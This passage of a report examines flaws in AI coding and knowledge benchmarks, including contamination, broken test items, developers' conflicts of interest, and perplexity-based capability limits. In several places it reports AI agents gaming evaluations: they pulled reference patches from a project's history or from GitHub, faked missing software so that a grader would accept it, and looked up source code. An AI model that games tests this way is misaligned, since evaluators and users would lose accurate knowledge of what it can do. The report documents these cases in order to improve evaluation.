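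A model can also exceed the 84% ceiling if it has information about what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem report does not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1, whose release notes introduce it.

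GPT-5.2's reported score was 80.0%, or 400 items, 18 short of the supposed ceiling of 418. If its 31 surprising solutions were all among the 82 faulty items, it solved only 369 of the other 418 and failed 49, so the benchmark had more room left than the raw score suggested. Later models scored well above the supposed ceiling. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by a company that sells coding tools, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on Verified, so that model must have passed at least 57 of the faulty items. It may have recalled the fixes or guessed the hidden requirements well, and OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict about what was impossible.

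To check for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the problem report, the reference patch and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 rounds. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. A second judge then checked whether GPT-5 had given away the solution in its questions in the strongest cases.

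All three models reproduced reference patches or exact details of the problem reports for some items. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of a patch when given only the item's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen these items before. But OpenAI didn't report how many items each model recalled, so the probe can't show how much of any score came from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same.

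SWE-bench's makers did not accept that public items make a test invalid. Ofir Press (2026), one of them, argued in June that models' initial scores of about 0% on such benchmarks show that they have not memorized the answers. This is a fair reply to the claim that exposure alone guarantees a high score. It is less convincing for later models, whose training data may include years of discussion of the items, and it doesn't explain the passages that OpenAI's probe recovered. SWE-bench's website still ranks models on Verified, and its default view shows results from running every model in the same harness.

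### SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended successor

In the February post, OpenAI advised developers to report results on SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder test that Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes how Scale AI tried to prevent leaks. Scale AI took the 731 public items from 11 projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own code. It hoped this would keep the projects out of training data. It also held back a second set from 12 projects and bought private code from start-ups for a third, commercial set. Scale AI's launch page, *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, reports that the top models scored around 23%, against more than 70% on Verified.

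A licence can deter developers from training on a benchmark but can't prevent it, and early evidence was only moderately reassuring. OpenAI's recall probe found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though cases were rarer and milder than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch.

The commercial set gives a rough comparison with code that no model should have seen. In the figures Morph collected, all eleven models with scores on both sets did worse on the private code, by 4.8 to 33.6 points. But the sets differ, so some of the drop may be due to harder problems, and Scale AI did not use the same harness for every result.

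The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 items done with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Unlike OpenAI's 138, these items were a random sample. Many had tests that barely checked the requested feature. One item requires registration to work without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another, from the project flipt, has a bug in its tests that makes a correct patch fail. A commenter who later audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the items unsolvable, and got no reply after reporting this to the benchmark's repository.

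SWE-Bench Pro's test environment also leaked answers. In March 2026 a user reported that it included each project's full history, where an agent could find the reference patch. Morph reports that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this on 21% of items in a 100-item trial. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

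OpenAI published its own audit on July 8 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious items. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one several times before a researcher made the final decision, and this review found 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the benchmark's 731. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged item and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The Decoder describes one item whose instructions call for a single space while the hidden test expects two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

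A model can score 80.3% even if 30% of the items are broken, because a model can still pass a broken item. Some items have tests so lenient that an incomplete patch passes, which raises scores. The table separates these items from the other broken ones, using OpenAI's figures for items whose main fault was a lenient test.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Items judged broken | 200 | 249 |
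| Main fault is a lenient test | about 30 | about 69 |
| Ceiling if a model fails every broken item | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Ceiling if it passes the lenient ones | 76.7% | 75.4% |

Lenient tests bring the ceiling to about 76%. A model scoring 80.3% passed 587 items, 26 to 36 more than that ceiling explains. Guesses and mistakes by the auditors may account for some of these passes, and recall and copying for others. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 had included a note on its SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

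Scale AI, which made the test, found better evidence of copying while revising it in response to the criticism. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes the revised test, reports that a leading model had copied reference patches verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the items it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those items. The loss of 114 passes is several times larger than the 26 to 36 that needed explaining, although this may not be the model that scored 80.3%.

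### What the repair revealed

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 items and removed 89, together two thirds of the test. For 228 of the repaired items, the fault was in the grading software or the test environment, and some repairs only reworded the instructions, so two thirds is not the share of items with wrong answers. The most common fault in the instructions was omitting a requirement that the tests enforced, which accounted for 119 repairs and 22 removals.

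Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the faults that AI agents and a human auditor had reported. Their rule was to correct the instructions and not the tests, because weakening a test to match its instructions would change what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original item nor the reference patch, then tried to solve each revised item from the text, and the team kept the revision only if that solution passed.

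The new harness lets an agent connect only to the model's server, and it applies the finished patch to a clean copy of the project before grading. The clean copy was necessary because some agents that could not download a piece of software made a fake version of it outside their patch, and the old grader would have accepted the fake.

On the 642 items that remain, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four. The team examined 27 items whose instructions had been repaired. Every system had failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Much of SWE-Bench Pro's apparent difficulty had come from missing information. The repaired test is fair but no longer ranks the best models. It still separates the cheaper ones, which score lower, from 87.2% upwards. Scores on the 51 hardest items range more widely, from 52.9% to 98.0%, but still don't separate the top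 four systems.

Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their harness prevents copying during the test but not memorization during training. Because the projects and their fixes are older than the models, a score of 99.4% may still include some recall, and the clean environment gives no way to tell how much.

### A competitor as auditor

OpenAI dismissed SWE-Bench Pro, a test on which its own models were losing. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, scored only 31 points on the test in Artificial Analysis's index, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, the system's overall score rose from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of an Anthropic rival.

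After the July audit, users on X complained that OpenAI had rejected the test as soon as Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, beat GPT-5.5 on it, according to Sina's AI-edited digest *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026). Morph's figures do show Grok 4.5 ahead, at 64.7% to 58.6%. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the same week as the audit, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. That model scored 64.6%, almost level with Grok 4.5 but well behind Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%.

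OpenAI had something to gain from the timing, but that doesn't establish a motive. An audit with agents and five engineers per item must have taken some time, and the complaint about Grok comes from social media. The evidence that the items were faulty is much stronger. An outsider had reported similar faults in February, when OpenAI was still recommending the test, and Artificial Analysis had dropped it before OpenAI did. Scale AI had the most reason to dispute the finding, but its own engineers later repaired or removed 480 items.

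An honest audit by a competitor can still distort a ranking, because the competitor chooses which benchmark to examine and when, and may look hardest at the items its own models fail. OpenAI's filter used models' attempts to find suspicious items, which is a sensible way to find tests that reject good work but not tests that accept bad work. The engineers who looked again found more than twice as many items with lenient tests as the agents had. A correction that removes mainly unfair failures will help every model somewhat, especially the models whose failures the auditor studied.

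Scale AI's repair also involved competing interests. Dan and colleagues work at Scale AI and at Reflection AI, which trains its own models, although the published results do not include a Reflection model. The remedy in both cases is to let others check the individual decisions. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the findings of its two 2026 audits without the labels for each item. It had released such labels for Verified in 2024.

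### Humanity's Last Exam and the cost of selecting for difficulty

Questions that experts write from scratch avoid the problems of recycled code, but the experts can be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 advanced academic questions, assembled for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, reported on the test's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse's literature-search agent and independent experts compared the official answers with published research.

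About 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with the research literature. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, the literature supported around 50% of the answers, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes the errors to a review in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

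The makers accepted only questions that leading models failed, which raises the share of faulty questions. If 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and models solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps only 19 of the 95 sound questions in every 100 submissions. It keeps nearly all 5 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. About a fifth of the accepted questions are then faulty, four times the original rate. The same effect left many impossible tests among OpenAI's 138 Verified items.

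By September 2025 the makers had responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers in a similar subset. The makers said the figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count against a question. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for settling disagreements. OpenAI's two groups of reviewers similarly reached 200 and 249 broken items from the same 286. Even the lower rate would put the noise ceiling for those subjects near 82%. Neither review is enough to set a ceiling for the whole exam, since chemistry and biology questions may be more or less error-prone than, say, math questions.

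### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes one norm for these problems, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also publish how reviewers checked the items and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a second score for that part. Under this norm, the Verified leaderboard in February 2026 would have given one score on all 500 items and another without the 82 faulty ones. Readers could then have seen whether a new record came from better coding or from passing impossible tests.

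Developers already disclose some evidence of leaked answers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it noted that its memorization screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra objects that companies keep the doubtful number in the headline and put the warning in a footnote. He would apply the same standard to developers' internal benchmarks, such as "Expert-SWE". OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on that test without describing its contents. Outsiders can at least rerun SWE-Bench Pro and dispute its items, which they can't do with an internal test.

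A trail also has to record what changed between versions. Dan and colleagues state that their revision of SWE-Bench Pro altered no reference patch. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), which uses items from both versions, reports that 3 of 71 shared items had a rewritten reference patch in the new version and additional tests that the old patch fails. Three items would barely change a score, but a public list of changes to each item would have shown which account was correct.

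For a public benchmark, publishing such a record takes little work beyond the audit itself. Publishing one for a held-out set is harder, because a list of the hidden requirements would give away part of the answers. The maker can still publish the number of faults and both scores, and show the individual decisions to a reviewer who has no model in the ranking.

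## Tests built by AI developers

A developer that builds a benchmark usually has its own models in the ranking. Its clearest advantage over outside test makers is access to unreleased models. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart including three internal models from August, September and November, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). A developer can try draft questions on such models, read the failed attempts and see what the newest one still can't do.

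Developers also need test results for their own safety decisions. Some have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities too dangerous to release without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, gives the example of helping people with only basic technical training create biological weapons. In one kind of test, novices work through simulated steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare success rates. A developer that relies on the result has reason to want it accurate, because a test that is too easy or too hard would mislead its own staff.

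Money helps too. Developers can hire professionals to write and grade tasks, or pay others to build a test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

The case against developers building the tests is that one company decides what to measure, how to run the models and whether to publish the score, and it can keep the test items private. GDPval, a test of office work that OpenAI released in autumn 2025, shows both the advantages and the problems.

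### GDPval, from occupation to win rate

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure how well models do work that people are paid for. The team, all at OpenAI, chose the occupations in three steps.

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product.
2. They used GPT-4o to label the tasks of each occupation, as listed in a US Labor Department database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight for important and frequent tasks.
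3. From each sector they kept about five qualifying occupations with the largest total wages. The final 44 earn about $3 trillion a year.

The team then recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in these occupations, and 14 on average. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each expert wrote tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and the average task takes a professional seven hours. At least three people reviewed each task, with an average of five reviewers.

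To grade a model, an expert in the same occupation reads the request and compares the model's product with the human one, without being told which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's product as better or equally good. OpenAI graded only 220 of the tasks this way, five per occupation. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took over an hour, so if the experts judged each pair separately, grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Few universities could pay for that each time a new model appears.

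Of the seven models tested at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated 47.6% of its products as good as or better than the human ones. Claude did especially well on appearance and layout, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on accuracy. OpenAI published the ranking even though a competitor's model came first, which counts against the suspicion that it had built the test to favor its own models.

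Claude was further from parity with the professionals than its 47.6% score suggests, because ties count in the model's favour. A model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties, for example, it would win 45% and score 55%. Treating the 220 tasks as a sample from a larger pool adds a margin of error of up to 6.6 points. The graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes guess which company's model had produced a file, since Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

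Test conditions also differed between companies. The team ran Claude through its consumer app so that it could use a new feature for creating files, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. In a separate experiment, they prompted GPT-5 to check its work, including by viewing its files as images. The prompt removed stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and raised its win rate by five points. The study reports no such tuning for the other companies' models. The gain may well carry over to real office work, but it also shows how much a developer can learn from owning the test and seeing why its model loses.

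OpenAI's choice of tasks limits what readers can conclude from the score. Each task includes all the information the worker needs, and the model submits its product without asking questions. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that requires proprietary software, personal data or conversation with coworkers, and they found that models do worse when a request gives less context. Given these limits, which they disclose, a buyer can't infer from a 50% win rate that the model can do half of a professional's job.

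OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for the 220 graded tasks and kept the other 1,100 private. Outsiders can run a new model on the public tasks, but they need experts to judge the results if they want a comparable score. OpenAI also offers a cheaper automated grader online. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agree with each other 71% of the time. However, it does not cover all 220 tasks, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for experts. OpenAI also trained the grader, and its own models are among those being compared. The private tasks would make a good twin test if developers began to train on the public ones, although only OpenAI can currently run it.

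### The missing score for GPT-6 Astra

The news site EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without a score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. The omission is noticeable because OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of an "AGI era".

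EconoTimes reports no explanation from OpenAI, which did publish an audit with its reasons when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. The score may have been disappointing, or OpenAI may not have wanted to pay for another round of expert grading. Experts may also now prefer the leading models' work so often that the score has little room left to rise. For that last problem, Patwardhan and colleagues proposed comparing new models with a strong older model instead of a person. The omission alone isn't evidence of a bad result, but readers can't rule one out.

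Developers often have a good reason to drop a test. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how they stopped reporting scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which OpenAI's models rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, which left little improvement to report. Anyone who doubts that explanation can run MMLU on a new model, because its questions and answers are public. Checking an unreported GDPval score would require hundreds of hours of expert grading or reliance on OpenAI's grader.

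A developer can also make its model look better, without inventing a score, by choosing which test settings to report. OpenAI's announcement for Astra highlighted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, recorded that score with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, and 62.7% with its standard one. Both results are genuine, but the 37-point gap comes from a single test, so it can't be used to estimate how far developers' figures usually exceed outsiders'.

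A developer could remove much of this doubt by stating before a launch which tests it will report and with which settings, because it would then have to explain any missing score.

### ProgramBench, a test open to repair

Meta took a more open approach with *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026), a test it released in May 2026. A model receives a working program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The idea resembles MirrorCode, the test from Epoch AI and METR. Two of ProgramBench's makers, John Yang and Ofir Press, had also worked on SWE-bench, and the new design avoids some of that test's faults.

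The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The model can run the original program any number of times but can't read its code or use the internet. It can use any programming language and has up to six hours and 1,000 steps. Hidden tests then give the original program and the model's version the same input and compare the results. An AI agent wrote these tests, about 249,000 in total, by exploring each original program and recording what the program did.

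These tests check only what the program does, so unlike many SWE-bench items, they can't require a particular function name. A model can also discover any behaviour the tests check for by running the original program. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command missing from the documentation. The remaining risk is that the tests miss something, since they can't cover every possible input. On several programs, though, they exercised about as much of the original code as the programmers' own tests did, or more.

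None of the nine models that Meta tested reproduced a single program completely. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Programs passing every test | Programs passing at least 95% of tests | Average model calls per program | Average cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
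| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Every model scored zero on the main measure, so it separated them no better than a saturated test would. On the 95% measure, Claude Opus 4.7 came first by a single program. GPT-5.4 stopped after 16 calls on average, although it was allowed up to 1,000 steps. Its result may partly reflect a tendency to stop early under default settings, and a harness that made it continue might have raised the score.

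Meta's conflict of interest was smaller than OpenAI's in one respect, because all nine models tested at launch came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The launch results therefore could not make Meta's own models look good or bad. Meta's team built the tasks with help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a competitor's model influenced what the tests check. It is unclear whether this favours Claude models.

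Meta released ProgramBench openly, so others could look for faults. Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, reports an audit of the released set in *ProgramBench Vetted* and names four areas for improvement: duplicate tests, flawed test environments, ways to cheat, and fairness. Duplicates matter because ProgramBench measures partial progress by the share of tests passed. If 300 of a program's 770 tests all check its help message, a model can get 39% of the score by copying that message.

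Vetto built 50 new tasks on the same principle as Meta's 200 instead of correcting the originals. For each program, it had five models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts, then removed duplicates. Other AI agents looked for leaks and tried to cheat, and people decided the unclear cases. Using models from several companies should reduce any bias towards one of them. But Vetto has a commercial reason to find fault with Meta's tasks, and it describes its own as held out. If they stay private, outsiders will be less able to check them than Meta's.

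Openness is a problem for Meta's test as well, because the original programs are public and models may have seen their code in training. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, a panel of AI judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up source code. Yang and colleagues also point out that their method can produce training data, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar tasks. That might make the model better at programming, but it would also make its score a weaker guide to how well it does work unlike the test.

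### Perplexity as a measure for limits

OpenAI has also proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which does not require anyone to write questions. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, by repeatedly guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text.

The calculation starts from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. AI Engineer, a site for software engineers, gives the standard formula for the average loss, which in simple notation is:

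L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens scored, and p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token xₜ given the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and L is also called log-perplexity.

Suppose a model gives the next three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so their average, L, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 has an L of 0.61 and a perplexity of 1.8. Lower perplexity is better, but the text must be new to the model, because a model that had memorized it would score far too well.

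Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction should be the best guide to progress in general. He also published OpenAI's figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarizes. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68.

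Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman, based a policy proposal on the measure. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Brockman and Altman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not set that limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify consequences for a company that exceeds it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

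### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shared Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to basing a limit on it, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as coding and are rewarded for good results.

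Kaplan supported this with OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
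| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability, but not the upper bound that a safety limit needs.

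Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure. A company facing a limit on pretraining would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead, which has its own safety problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train.

An outside estimate suggests that a limit on perplexity would still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially if companies moved all their effort to other kinds of training.

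The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they depend on the data and on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 12 on the same page, but one splits it into ten tokens and the other into eight. Their average losses are 1.2 and 1.5, although they predicted the page equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to use the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the values. Mowshowitz also relays a worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluation text is small.

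Kaplan proposes several measures instead of one, which Faisal lists as a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what matters for safety, but the capability score, unlike perplexity, works only while some of the benchmarks behind it are still hard enough for the best models. A reference page on the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, notes that Anthropic's version mixes public benchmarks with internal ones, so outsiders can't fully reproduce its scores.

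### What each company stands to gain

Kaplan and Pachocki signed an earlier letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary, and Fortune (2026) reports that both companies endorsed it. The companies still compete, and each prefers a measure for which it has its own internal data.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. In return, a common limit would bind those competitors too. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after a safety incident, "at a real competitive cost", and argues that without shared rules cautious companies fall behind. A limit on pretraining would also leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. Mowshowitz reads the curve as showing that reinforcement learning and the shift to reasoning models produced almost all of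 OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit set today could restrict its next models.

Anthropic has a similar reason to resist a limit on loss. 机器之心 describes a large drop in loss for Anthropic's internal November model and a clear gain in capability over its best public model. A limit near current levels might stop Anthropic from going further, whereas a capability index would give it more control over the measurement. This incentive doesn't weaken Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o3, which uses OpenAI's published losses, although the capability scores come from Anthropic. Neither company has proposed a number for the limit, so nobody can yet say which of them it would hurt more.

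Perplexity removes the need for experts to write questions, but someone still has to choose the text, keep it out of every company's training data and confirm the result. Outsiders can't confirm the result alone, because the calculation requires the probabilities from the raw pretrained model, which companies with closed models don't release. Kaplan suggests placing independent auditors inside the companies to verify such measurements. They could check a perplexity score as well as a capability index, and confirm whether a company had run a test without publishing the score.

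## Tests built by universities and open collaborations

Outsiders can check a university's benchmark more easily than a developer's private one, because academics usually publish the items, the answers and a paper explaining both. Typically, a small team chooses an ability to measure, gathers items, tests some models on them and submits the paper to a conference. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 such papers and recorded where the items came from. Teams wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of the papers, reused older benchmarks in 42.6% and had a language model generate items in 31.2%, and many combined these sources.

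### What peer review checks

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has a separate track for benchmark papers. In 2026 its reviewers had four weeks to write their reports. NeurIPS asks them to judge how rigorously the team designed the tasks and chose the items, whether the paper deals with saturation, and whether another team could rerun the test. Reviewers must be able to open the dataset without asking the authors for it, but the guidelines only "strongly encourage" authors to supply the code for reproducing a benchmark.

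None of the mandatory checks for benchmarks and datasets covers whether the reference answers are right. A few reviewers couldn't verify thousands of specialist answers in four weeks, and the track forbids them to use language models. Reviewers also may not try to find out who wrote the paper, which protects unknown teams from prejudice but makes it hard to ask whether the benchmark's makers have a stake in one of the ranked models.

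Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, reviewed 445 benchmark papers that had appeared at six leading conferences by 2024, so their findings show what peer reviewers have accepted. They selected the papers from an initial 46,114 using a keyword search, an AI filter and a manual check. A group of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most gave readers no way to tell whether a lead was real or due to chance. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the test measured what they claimed. Most defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".

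Benchmarks that take questions from convenient sources can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a math contest that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers. The percentages in the review are approximate, because pairs of experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

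*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier assessment, examined fewer benchmarks in more detail. It scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, such as whether domain experts took part and whether users had someone to contact. Each criterion earned 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, and an average of 10 counted as reasonably good. GPQA averaged 11.0 and MMLU 5.5, the lowest score, though developers reported results on both together without mentioning the difference in quality. The makers of 14 benchmarks had neither tested any model more than once nor reported statistical uncertainty, and 17 benchmarks had no easy-to-use script for reproducing the published results.

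All 46 criteria carry equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as help from domain experts. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark makers could raise their scores by meeting the easy criteria and that the assessment does not establish construct validity. A high score shows that a benchmark is well documented and usable, but its answers may still be wrong.

In response to such criticism, NeurIPS renamed its "Datasets & Benchmarks" track "Evaluations & Datasets" for 2026 and told authors to explain which claims their data can support and under what assumptions. That addresses the vague definitions, but benchmark makers and later users still have to find wrong answers.

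### GPQA and the gap between experts and non-experts

David Rein, Samuel Bowman and six colleagues built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023 and had other people take the test before its release to look for wrong answers. Bowman had also worked on GLUE and SuperGLUE. The full set has 448 multiple-choice science questions, according to Mercor's *GPQA Diamond*.

1. An expert writes a question in their own field.
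2. Other experts in that field try to answer it. If they arrive at the official answer, the question is probably clear and the answer right.
3. Skilled people from other fields try it with access to the web. If they fail, the question probably needs more than a good search.

Experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Guessing among four options would average 25%. The 31-point gap is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge. But for the 35% of questions that experts missed, either the expert or the official answer was wrong.

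Most published scores are for Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, these are questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. Artificial Analysis gives the 65% and 34% as results for Diamond, but under this rule they fit only the full set, because the validators got every Diamond question right. The validators' perfect score isn't a fair human score for Diamond, because some of them will have been lucky and a new group of experts would probably miss a few questions.

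In Vals AI's tests on GPQA, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.3% and the reasoning model o1 scored 73.2%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 91.7% in November 2025. By September 2026 the best score had risen only to 95.5%, and the first and fifth models were three questions apart. This fits Greg Burnham's judgement on the Epoch AI podcast that GPQA was "only really saturated in winter of 2025". Vals AI no longer runs GPQA on new models.

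GPQA selected questions for difficulty by testing people, so it did not remove those that models could already answer. A good model in 2024 solved about half of its Diamond subset, which left room for weaker models to score lower and stronger ones to score higher.

### Humanity's Last Exam, a test with a thousand authors

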